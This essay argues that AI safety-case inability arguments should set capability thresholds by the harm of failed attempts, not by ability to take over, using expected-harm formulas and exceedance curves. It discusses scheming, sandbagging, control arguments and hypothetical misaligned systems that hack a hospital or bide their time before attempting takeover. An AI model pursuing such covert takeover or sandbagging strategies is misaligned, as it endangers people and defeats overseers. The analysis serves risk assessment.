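# Setting AI inability thresholds by potential damage rather than by ability to take over

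## Safety cases, inability arguments and the outcome they rule out

An inability argument is the argument that an AI system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome even if it or a user tried to. AI developers use such arguments to justify releasing a system or using it internally, usually by pointing to tests that the system failed. The argument holds only while the system's measured ability is below some capability threshold, and where to set that threshold depends on the outcome the developer wants to rule out. One candidate is takeover, in which an AI system or a group of systems gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Another is any harm above a stated size, whether or not the system achieves its goal.

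Two AI systems can both fail to take over yet do very different amounts of damage. Suppose that two systems are misaligned, meaning their objectives differ from what their developers intended, and that both try to take over. System A breaks into a regional hospital network to get computing power and passwords. It locks the staff out of patient records, operations stop, and some patients die. Nine days later, engineers have rebuilt the machines and System A has lost all its access. System B never gets past the first login page.

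Neither system could have taken over, so both fall below a *takeover threshold*, the level of capability at which a system might succeed in taking over. A *damage threshold* is the level at which a system might cause more than a stated amount of harm, whether or not it succeeds in taking over. If that amount is ten deaths, System A is probably above the threshold and System B is below it. If it is a million deaths, both are below it, so the number matters as much as the kind of threshold. As long as takeover itself counts as more than the stated amount of harm, any system that crosses the takeover threshold also crosses the damage threshold, which makes the damage threshold the stricter of the two.

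System A's nine days are an example of a *failed attempt*, a harmful course of action that does not reach the system's goal, however much damage it does. A system's *damage potential* is the harm it could do in a stated setting, whether or not it reaches its goal. It is given at a stated probability level, such as the amount of harm that one attempt in a hundred would exceed. The setting matters because it determines the system's *access*, meaning the tools, permissions and connected systems through which it can act. System A could not lock anyone out if it had no route into the hospital. Little has been written on the choice between the two thresholds, which have no standard names, but most of the concepts needed to describe the choice come from a few papers published in 2024.

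### What a safety case is

Inability arguments normally appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), they spread to other industries after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

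Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that specifies the conditions under which the case holds. A safety case has to reach a conclusion about outcomes, so a report showing only that a company ran the best available tests is not enough. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

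In the older tradition of safety engineering, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Feakins and colleagues point out. Boilers and aircraft have no aims, so nobody asks whether they achieved them when they fail. That question arises only when the hazard might pursue a goal. By the standards of safety engineering, a damage threshold is therefore normal, and a takeover threshold needs special justification.

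Buhl and colleagues attach a damage threshold to an inability argument in their worked example. Their sample objective counts risk as unacceptable if the system has a probability of $10^{-7}$ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer this objective only as an illustration and do not claim that anyone could verify such a probability for a current system.

### The inability argument, step by step

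Most later work builds on the form set out in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four categories and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (*inability*), is in jail (*control*) or does not steal (*trustworthiness*), or because the head of a security firm says it is secure (*deference*). Inability is the most demanding claim about a system's weakness, because it has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

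To build the argument, the developer first lists concrete unacceptable outcomes, because "the system won't cause a catastrophe" is too abstract to test. A red team (people who play the adversary) then lists the strategies users or the system itself could use to cause those outcomes. For each strategy, the red team designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the dangerous activity they stand for.

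The next step is *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tooling or training to bring out the best performance a system is capable of. A low score proves little if the evaluators did this badly or if the system was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and see whether it still fails. If it does, the developer concludes that the outcomes are out of reach, assuming that the system will not pick up the missing abilities while it is in use and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Since red teams always miss something, they also ask for a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing easier versions of each task and finding that the system fails even at versions much easier than the dangerous one.

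In one of their examples, the unacceptable outcome is that AI systems autonomously acquire destructive power. The strategy is for the systems to survive and replicate on the internet, at a profit, until they have gathered significant financial resources. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

If only the first entry changes, to "an AI system causes more than ten deaths", the list of strategies grows, because it has to include plans that would never have achieved a takeover. For example, a red team might not list breaking into a hospital for its computers as a takeover strategy, but would need to consider it here. The proxy tasks change with the strategies, so getting administrator rights on a simulated clinical network matters more than opening an account somewhere. The elicitation effort also goes into different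 skills.

A system that cannot complete one essential step of a takeover plan cannot complete the plan. A developer can therefore rule out takeover by showing that the system reliably fails at a single late step, such as keeping copies running after people have started hunting for them. But failure at a late step does not prevent damage from the earlier steps. To rule out damage, the developer has to show that the system fails before the harm passes the stated size, which may be quite early. This is an inference from the structure that Clymer and colleagues set out, not a claim they make.

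Their own definitions leave room for either threshold. A catastrophe, for them, is "large-scale devastation of a specified severity", and their examples of severity are billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths. An AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. Nothing in that wording requires the system to have got what it wanted. A takeover attempt that collapsed after killing five thousand people would count in full. (They also recommend lower acceptable probabilities for graver harms, so the severity need not be a single line.)

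Feakins and colleagues object that a damage threshold fits poorly with hazard analysis. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. This is a fair objection to where the threshold is set, but a weaker one to basing it on damage, because a developer who counts only takeover has also set a threshold, and a far higher one.

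Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) raise a more practical worry in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. Their top-level objective is "no unacceptable cyber risk", with no figure attached. They chose a qualitative threshold, arguing that nobody can yet evaluate quantitative risk thresholds reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. This counts against objectives like the $10^{-7}$ above, but much less against naming a size of harm, since a developer can specify "a thousand deaths" without claiming to know the probability precisely.

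One rule in the same template supports the case for damage thresholds. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, those requiring the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything worse. Doing damage while failing to take over must be at least as easy as doing damage and also taking over, so under their rule developers should first test whether a system could do damage in a failed attempt.

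### Scheming inability and harm inability

The argument so far covers misuse by people as well as action by the system itself. For the second, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the probability of a bad outcome into factors. Scheming, in their usage, means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. With $U$ for "the scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome at some point in its lifecycle", they write:

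$$P(U) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

They do not think anyone can fill in these numbers accurately. They use the decomposition to show that a small value for any one factor makes the whole product small, so a developer can choose which factor to reduce.

*Scheming inability* is an argument against the first: the system cannot reason its way to a covert plan and carry it out, perhaps because it does not understand its own situation well enough. *Harm inability* is an argument against the third: even if the system schemes, it cannot bring about the unacceptable outcome, even with no human trying to stop it. A developer can claim harm inability in general or for one setting only. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman persuasion skills that works only as a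 classifier and so has nobody to persuade.

The choice between takeover and damage directly affects the third factor. If "unacceptable outcome" means takeover, the factor is the chance that a scheming system succeeds in taking over. If it means harm above a stated size, the factor also includes failed takeover attempts that cause that much harm, so it can only stay the same or rise. For System A, it rises from roughly zero to a substantial probability.

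Showing that an AI system can't scheme rules out an outcome only if the system can't produce that outcome without scheming, an assumption that Balesni and colleagues state themselves. The assumption is plausible for takeover, because people would presumably notice and resist an open attempt, but it looks doubtful for damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six external reviewers, addresses this point. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned objectives, partly because severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

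The reviewers then looked for cases of harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. These cases show that one change through a privileged channel can pass a damage threshold without anyone gaining control of anything, so "cannot scheme well" does not imply "cannot do severe harm". Both were human mistakes, so they are not evidence of how likely an AI system is to do the same.

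Balesni and colleagues list some unacceptable outcomes that are neither takeover nor damage in the usual sense, such as an AI system gaining the ability to run code unmonitored during a high-stakes deployment, or poisoning its successor's training data without anyone noticing. These are losses of safeguards, and a developer who uses them as the threshold will catch some attempts before anyone gets hurt. The developer still needs a damage threshold, because harm can occur with every safeguard nominally in place.

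### Capability evaluations as upper bounds

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by Clymer, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces a numerical upper bound on the score a model will reach on some *risk metric* in a particular deployment. The evaluator specifies the risk metric, builds a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to a bound on the risk metric. The metric can be binary, or it can be continuous, like the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into company code per month.

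A takeover threshold uses a binary metric, whether the system could succeed in taking over. Evaluators usually estimate this from the *success rate*, the share of runs in which the system completes the task they set. A damage threshold needs a continuous metric, such as deaths, dollars or days without patient records, and a cut-off. Evaluators could also phrase the damage question as a yes/no question ("does the harm exceed ten deaths?"), but they would have to measure the harm to answer it. A system with a success rate of zero on a takeover task could still cause any number of days without records. Evaluators also can't calculate *expected harm*, the sum of possible harms each multiplied by its probability, from a success rate alone.

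Elicitation pushes a system towards its best performance. For takeover, the best performance is also the most dangerous, so elicitation gives an upper bound on the danger. When the threshold is set by damage, the most skilled performance may not be the most harmful. A skilled intruder might copy the passwords it wants and leave the hospital running, while a clumsy one might crash the records server by accident. If evaluators train the system to intrude well and then record the damage, they may record less than the untrained system would have done. The essay's definition still works here, but evaluators have to elicit the worst damage as well as the best attempt. This too is an inference from the definition, and how often skill and damage diverge in practice is an empirical question.

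### How far developers and researchers still rely on inability

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues observed that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments. The British government's AI Security Institute summarised its work with Goemans in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which described inability as the implicit argument behind any use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of unacceptable outcomes, but they were judging the systems of early 2024.

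Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong and practical but weak in scalability. They expected the arguments to stop working as AI systems became more capable, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. AISI added that confidence in an inability argument should decline even before a system reaches the threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold matter more as test results get closer to it.

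Researchers in 2026 still write and examine inability arguments, but more often as one component of a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list claims about capability as one of three types of claim that a safety case may contain. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, treat DeepMind's case as a possible component of a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. They say that companies buying frontier AI would benefit from such component cases, which developers do not currently supply.

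Developers who move on to control arguments still have to choose which outcome to rule out. Balesni and colleagues treat control as a form of inability argument, where the argument is that the system cannot cause the unacceptable outcome given the monitoring and restrictions around it. If that outcome is takeover, safeguards that stop System A on the ninth day are good enough.

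## How harm from failed attempts enters an expected-harm estimate

Safeguards that stop System A on the ninth day prevent a takeover, but not the patient deaths in the first eight days. We can weigh those deaths against the small chance that System A succeeds by including both in one estimate of expected harm.

Let $q$ be the chance that the system makes an attempt in a given year, $p$ the chance that the attempt succeeds, $S$ the harm if it succeeds, and $F$ the average harm if it fails. Without an attempt, this route produces no harm. With one, the average harm is $p \times S$ from success plus $(1-p) \times F$ from failure, so

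$$\text{expected harm} = q \times [\,p \times S + (1-p) \times F\,]$$

This formula applies ordinary conditional expectation to failed attempts and does not come from the AI safety literature. The decomposition by Balesni and colleagues in the previous section has no term for the size of the harm. If the unacceptable outcome is takeover, their first two factors correspond roughly to $q$ and their third to $p$. The decomposition therefore gives the same result for two systems with the same $q$ and $p$, even if one does far more damage when it fails.

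An argument that a system cannot take over puts an upper bound on $p$. If a developer shows that $p$ is at most one in a million, success contributes at most a millionth of $S$ per attempt. The failure term hardly changes, because $1-p$ is already close to 1, so failures contribute about $q \times F$ however small $p$ becomes. The argument's conclusion does not bound $F$. The supporting evidence sometimes does, as with System B, but a system that fails only at a late step can have a low $p$ and a high $F$.

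### When failures outweigh success

The numbers in this example are made up, and no published estimate stands behind them. Suppose $q$ is 0.001 a year, $p$ is one in a million, a successful takeover kills all 8 billion people, and a failed attempt kills 10,000 on average. Then

$$\text{success: } 0.001 \times 10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8 \text{ expected deaths a year}$$

$$\text{failure: } 0.001 \times (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 10^{4} \approx 10 \text{ expected deaths a year}$$

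The developer could correctly argue that this system almost certainly couldn't take over, but more than half of the expected deaths would come from failed attempts. If $F$ were 10 deaths instead, failures would add only 0.01 deaths a year, and the developer could ignore them. If $F$ were a million deaths, failures would add 1,000 a year.

Setting the two terms equal, $p \times S = (1-p) \times F$, gives the break-even value of $p$:

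$$p^{*} = \frac{F}{S + F}$$

The chance of an attempt, $q$, cancels out. With $S$ at 8 billion deaths:

| Average deaths per failed attempt ($F$) | Break-even $p$ |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1.25 in a billion |
| 10,000 | about 1.25 in a million |
| 1 million | about 1.25 in ten thousand |

Failures contribute more expected harm than success only when the probability of success is below the break-even value, so they are the larger part of the problem only for systems that are very unlikely to win. These are exactly the systems for which developers make inability arguments. A developer whose system has a 1% chance of taking over cannot argue inability, and $F$ would have to exceed 80 million deaths before failures mattered more than success.

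The failure term is probably largest for systems that can do a lot of damage but can't take over. The weakest systems don't have the worst failures, because $F$ falls along with $p$ as systems get weaker, and System B contributes almost nothing to either term. How wide a range of systems has a large failure term depends on their access and skills, and on whether a system with almost no chance of taking over would try at all.

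### Worst cases and the exceedance curve

Because $F$ is an average, it can be low even when a failed attempt has a small chance of causing a disaster. A developer might therefore prefer to limit the worst harm a failed attempt could do, but would then need to set a probability below which it ignores outcomes. Without that cutoff, the worst case for almost any system is an attempt that kills billions of people and fails at the final step, with harm close to $S$. Systems differ in how likely that outcome is, so damage potential is always stated with a probability level.

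An *exceedance curve* avoids having to choose one floor in advance. For every size of harm $x$, it gives the chance that the actual harm $H$ exceeds $x$. The curve starts at the chance of any harm at all and falls as $x$ grows. If takeover is the largest harm, the curve's right-hand end is the chance of takeover. The area under the curve equals expected harm:

$$E[H] = \int_0^{\infty} P(H > x)\,dx$$

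A damage threshold limits the height of the curve at a chosen size of harm, while a takeover threshold limits only its right-hand end.

Consider two more invented systems, C and D, with the same $q$, $p$ and $S$ as before and the same $F$ of 10,000 deaths. Every failed attempt by System C kills exactly 10,000 people. With System D, one failed attempt in 500 kills 5 million people and the others kill nobody. The annual chances are as follows:

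| Deaths | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| More than 100,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 500,000 |
| More than 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Systems C and D both have about 18 expected deaths a year. With a floor of one in 10,000 a year, System C's damage potential is 10,000 deaths and System D's is zero. Lowering the floor to one in a million leaves System C's at 10,000 but raises System D's to 5 million. The ranking therefore depends on the floor, and a developer who sets the floor after seeing the estimates can choose which system looks more dangerous.

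Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether an organisation may deploy an AI system, offers a way around the floor. Alongside expected loss, the framework requires a *stressed loss* for grave harms: the loss in a named scenario that is severe but plausible, with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. A low expected loss can't substitute for it. This spares developers from inventing tail probabilities they can't defend. The word "plausible" then does the job of the floor, though, and people can't argue about a figure nobody has written down. (Srivastava states that the framework has had no empirical validation.)

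### Lower probabilities for graver harms

Clymer and colleagues advise setting lower acceptable probabilities for graver harms, and they base this on a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The matrix has five levels of likelihood, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Some of the 25 combinations are unacceptable, and graver harms become unacceptable at lower likelihoods. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the severity levels in a matrix for AI could range from the loss of 10 to 100 lives to "total human disempowerment", with a much lower acceptable probability for disempowerment.

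Other industries commonly set limits of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and report that thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity values seem much more common than those with one. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above $10^{-4}$ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight at most once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, so a developer would first decide how high the exceedance curve may be and then work out which level of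 ability keeps the curve within that limit.

Under separate limits, failed attempts must meet a limit of their own. The illustrative objective of Buhl and colleagues, described in the previous section, allows an annual chance of at most about $10^{-7}$ for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. System C's annual chance of takeover is $10^{-9}$, which is within this limit if takeover is the only such event considered. But its failed attempts have an annual chance of $10^{-3}$ of killing 10,000 people, which is ten thousand times the limit.

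If the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes $10^{-8}$ for 10,000 deaths and $1.25 \times 10^{-14}$ for 8 billion. System C then exceeds the first limit by a factor of 100,000 and the second by a factor of 80,000. These factors have the same 10 to 8 ratio as the expected deaths, because tightening the limit in proportion to deaths is equivalent to limiting expected harm. People who think a takeover is worse than its death toll have to tighten the limit more than proportionally. This seems reasonable, since nobody can undo a takeover.

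If evaluators check each scenario in a matrix separately, a developer could split failed attempts into a hundred scenarios, each rare enough to pass, even though their total probability would be too high. The exceedance curve avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of every route to harm of a given size.

### Many instances and repeated attempts

Developers run many copies of a model at once, and each copy may try more than once. If $n$ attempts are independent, the formula's terms for success and failure both grow roughly $n$-fold while $n \times p$ stays small, so their ratio stays about the same. But the inability argument gets weaker, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a million, ten thousand attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a takeover. A developer who has bounded $p$ for one attempt therefore still needs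 an argument about how many attempts there will be.

If $F$ stayed at 10,000 deaths per failed attempt, ten thousand failures would also kill 100 million people, but no government would let the total get that high. Balesni and colleagues make a related point, that human red teams can learn from failed attacks but an AI system mostly can't, because people will probably catch its failures. If people recognise the first failed attempt and withdraw the model, $F$ enters the formula about once. It enters many times if failures pass for ordinary outages, or if all the copies act before anyone can respond.

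*Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple insurance model of repeated events, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss drawn from a probability distribution. The expected total loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. The model needs no separate term for failed attempts, because a failed attempt is just another event with a loss. But as *Dark Speculation* points out, even the basic version requires specifying the loss distribution for a single event, which is the hard part for AI.

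The basic version also treats events as independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. For example, 1,000 copies might each have a 0.001 chance of an attempt per year, with 10,000 deaths per failure. If they act independently, there will be about one attempt a year, and it is practically impossible for failed attempts to kill more than a million people in a year. If they all act together or not at all, there is a 0.1% chance each year of a thousand simultaneous attempts and 10 million deaths. Expected deaths from failures are about 10,000 a year in both cases. Srivastava states the general rule that expected losses add up whether or not events are independent, but dependence matters for everything beyond the average. The 10 million figure may also be too low, since a country with a thousand crippled hospitals would have nowhere to send the patients.

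Dependence affects safeguards in the same way. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, a developer who assumes independence will expect them to fail together 2% of the time. Srivastava's bounds show that the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%.

### How much harm a takeover does

The example assumed that a takeover kills everyone, but it might kill few people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment is possible even if people survive and remain prosperous. It need not begin with a disaster, since institutions could gradually hand over authority until they had no realistic way to take it back.

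A failed attempt could easily kill more people than a relatively bloodless takeover. Suppose a successful takeover kills 1,000 people and a failed one kills 10,000, perhaps because people fight back. Success and failure then contribute equally to expected deaths when the probability of success, $p$, is 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. If deaths are the only harm that counts, failed attempts therefore account for most of the expected harm from nearly any system. A damage threshold stated only in deaths could also miss a bloodless takeover, so a developer who switches to a threshold in deaths or dollars has to list takeover as a separate unacceptable outcome.

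Sources disagree about how heavily loss of control itself should count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes two positions in the literature. The more common one treats loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, so $S$ includes only the harm that follows from it. The other treats losing control as a harm in itself, alongside deaths and financial losses, so $S$ is large even if nobody dies. Srivastava would avoid a common unit and record non-monetary harms separately, which suits this problem well. The drawback is that the formula then gives two results, one for deaths and one for control, and someone has to compare them by judgement.

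Loss of control can also come in degrees short of takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a category called *deviation*, for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. But ease of containment is a poor stand-in for $F$, since people died even though engineers contained System A within nine days.

### The objection from future generations

Eight billion deaths may also be far too low a figure for $S$. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and longtermists, who hold that people in the far future matter a great deal morally, consider this most of the loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

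If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then roughly $10^{16}$ people will live. With $S$ at that figure and $F$ at 10,000, the break-even $p$ falls to one in a trillion. In the original example, success now accounts for 10 million expected lives lost a year, while failure still accounts for 10. Success therefore contributes far more expected harm than failure at almost any $p$ that a developer could hope to establish.

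Some philosophers deny that failing to come into existence harms anyone, and on their view $S$ stays at 8 billion. The objection still applies to anyone who is unsure, because giving the longtermist view even a 1% weight leaves $S$ at $10^{14}$. It also largely holds even though a takeover might leave people alive, because a longtermist may think that permanent disempowerment forfeits most of the future's value too.

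A better reply is that failed attempts can damage the future too. An AI system could release a pathogen or set off a nuclear war as part of a plan, lose its own hardware in the chaos, and leave humanity unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki count irreversible collapse as an existential outcome even when people survive it. Let $r$ be the chance that a failed attempt does this. If $r \times S$ makes up nearly all of $F$, then $S$ appears in both terms and drops out of the comparison, which then depends on whether $r$ is larger than $p$. With $r$ at one in 100,000 and $p$ at one in a million, failures contribute about ten times as much expected harm as success, no matter how large $S$ is. These values are invented too, and there is little evidence about $r$, though it is presumably tiny for most failed attempts. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that severe disruption doesn't by itself lead to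 extinction, and that an argument for extinction also has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

The objection also creates a problem for a developer who uses it. A loss of 10 million expected lives a year is unacceptable by any ordinary standard, so a $p$ of one in a million would no longer be low enough. Reducing the expected loss from success to 10 lives a year would require a $p$ of one in a trillion. Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed to bound a failure rate with 95% confidence as 29 for a rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. By the same formula, a rate of one in a trillion would require about 3 trillion trials. Developers can argue that a system lacks an ability instead of relying on trial counts, but it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure of their own argument. A developer who sets $F$ aside because of future generations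 therefore can't rely on the takeover-inability argument, except perhaps for very weak systems.

The objection still holds as a point about priorities. If a measure lowers $p$ but raises $F$, a longtermist should usually take it, and should spend more effort on preventing takeover than on limiting the damage from failures. But the damage from failures still needs a limit, because ten expected deaths a year matter just as much when a far worse outcome is possible. Aviation regulators, for example, don't relax their limits on crashes just because an asteroid could kill everyone.

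### How recent risk models count failure

Several groups published quantitative risk models for AI in 2025 and 2026. Most of the models that split attacks into successes and failures have no term for $F$.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of a triggering event, the probability that every required step succeeds, and the resulting harm. For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. An attempt that fails at any required step adds no harm to the estimate. They intended the method to cover loss of control as well, but had tested it most extensively on cyberattacks.

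*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyberattack models and measures harm in dollars per successful attack. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one model, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, and language models playing the role of experts did the same for the other eight. The models treat each step as either a success or a failure, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. For instance, an intruder might partly succeed at getting in and leave the victim with higher recovery costs, which the models don't capture. The paper says this gap is hard to fill because attackers publish very little, and what they do publish is typically about attacks that worked.

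Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure to compare companies' thresholds. They multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, and stress that the parameter values are their own illustrative assumptions. Their evidence about success comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and completed none of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and completed two. Their lowest proposed threshold is a completion rate distinguishable from zero. Opus 4.6 falls below it, and the formula has no term for the damage an intruder might do by getting halfway through a company's network.

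This simplification may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime. A phishing email that nobody opens does very little harm, and the money a criminal wants is a large part of the harm. The data may also include some of the harm from failed attacks. Anterola and colleagues anchor their baseline to an estimate of about $500 billion in annual global harm from cybercrime, which includes spending on defence. If modellers divide such a total among successful attacks, the figure for each success includes part of the harm from failures. Neither reason applies to takeover, because people would start to get hurt long before an attempt reached its goal, and there is no historical total to divide.

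Srivastava follows the same pattern for misuse, multiplying the probability of an attempt, the probability of success and the severity given success. His formula for technical failures is more useful here. It multiplies the probability that a failure occurs, the probability that it leads to harm despite the safeguards and the severity of that harm. "Failure" means that the AI system malfunctions, not that it fails to achieve its own goal. If an unauthorised attempt counts as the malfunction, the formula covers all the harm the attempt does, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Srivastava doesn't propose this use, but it would need no new mathematics.

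Rare, extreme harms are a further problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want results of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", as an exceedance curve would give, but their simulation gives the chance that *average* annual harm is above some amount. This is because it varies only the experts' uncertainty about each parameter, not the luck of individual outcomes. A system like D, with rare failures that kill millions, could therefore look the same as System C. They say the method probably underestimates risk when rare catastrophes account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately. The cyber paper adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is the number required for a damage threshold.

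## Whether an AI that cannot take over would attempt something harmful

In the expected-harm formula, the damage from failed attempts counts only if the system makes an attempt. The examples above set the probability of an attempt, $q$, at 0.001 a year without explaining why a system with almost no chance of succeeding would try. If such systems practically never try, $q$ is close to zero for the systems that developers argue are safe because they cannot take over, and it hardly matters how much harm a failure would do. This is the most serious argument against damage thresholds, because if it is right, ruling out takeover is enough even when a failed attempt could kill many people.

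### The narrow-range argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, what kind of event might make governments and researchers much more worried about existential risk from AI. In his example, an AI about as smart as a very smart politician escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it. He doubted that anything like this would happen, because he thought very few levels of ability lie between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail. He also thought a system within that range would probably realise this and wait for a better opportunity.

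Even if AI systems improve gradually at everything, they could learn to judge their chances of taking over before they are able to do it, so they might make no small attempts before a serious one. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain doesn't see small mutinies before the big one.

Damage also doesn't have to rise in step with ability. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. But they don't rule out a disaster caused by a weaker system. They say that any disaster people survive and learn from would almost have to come from an AI much less capable than the one they fear, such as one a terrorist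 uses to make a bioweapon. They worry that people would draw the wrong lesson from it, but the deaths would still count toward a damage threshold.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked Kokotajlo in reply whether he thought the same was true of humans. Christiano found the narrow range plausible if the AI had to take over a country, but not if it only had to kill plenty of people or badly scare those who heard about it.

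His reply shows that the width of the range depends on the size of the harm. A system might be able to kill ten people long before it could take over, but one able to kill a billion is probably close to being able to take over. So the narrow-range argument is much stronger against a damage threshold of a billion deaths than against one of ten. Kokotajlo had also set a demanding test by counting only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. Christiano thought that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. An AI that killed a thousand people in what looked like an ordinary accident could cross a damage threshold without changing anyone's mind.

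Access can widen the range too. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. Coming out of that war in charge would take far more intelligence. Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that might cause ten million or more deaths. He contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough for complete world domination. In this report's terms, Sotala's concept is a damage threshold set at ten million deaths.

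Even a narrow range could have dangerous systems in it for a long time. If the leading developer's models cross it in six months, other developers' models will enter it later, and people may keep running old models that are still within it.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo described the failed attempt he found most plausible. An AI within the range, perhaps with little to gain from waiting, tries to escape and take over with a 1% chance of success, makes some progress and fails. He gave about a 5% chance to something like this happening, which is not low by the standard of a safety limit. Suppose we spread the 5% over ten years and a thousand AI systems, and assume that one such attempt in ten kills 1,000 people. Each system then has a chance of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year of causing those deaths, five times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective. The time span, the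 number of systems and the share of attempts that kill are all invented, so the factor of five means little by itself, but the assumptions would have to be considerably more favourable to make a 5% credence negligible.

### What follows if the argument is right

If the range is narrow, the damage threshold and the takeover threshold are at nearly the same level of ability. A developer who chooses the damage threshold then has to stop relying on inability only slightly earlier, so a narrow range is a poor reason to prefer the takeover threshold.

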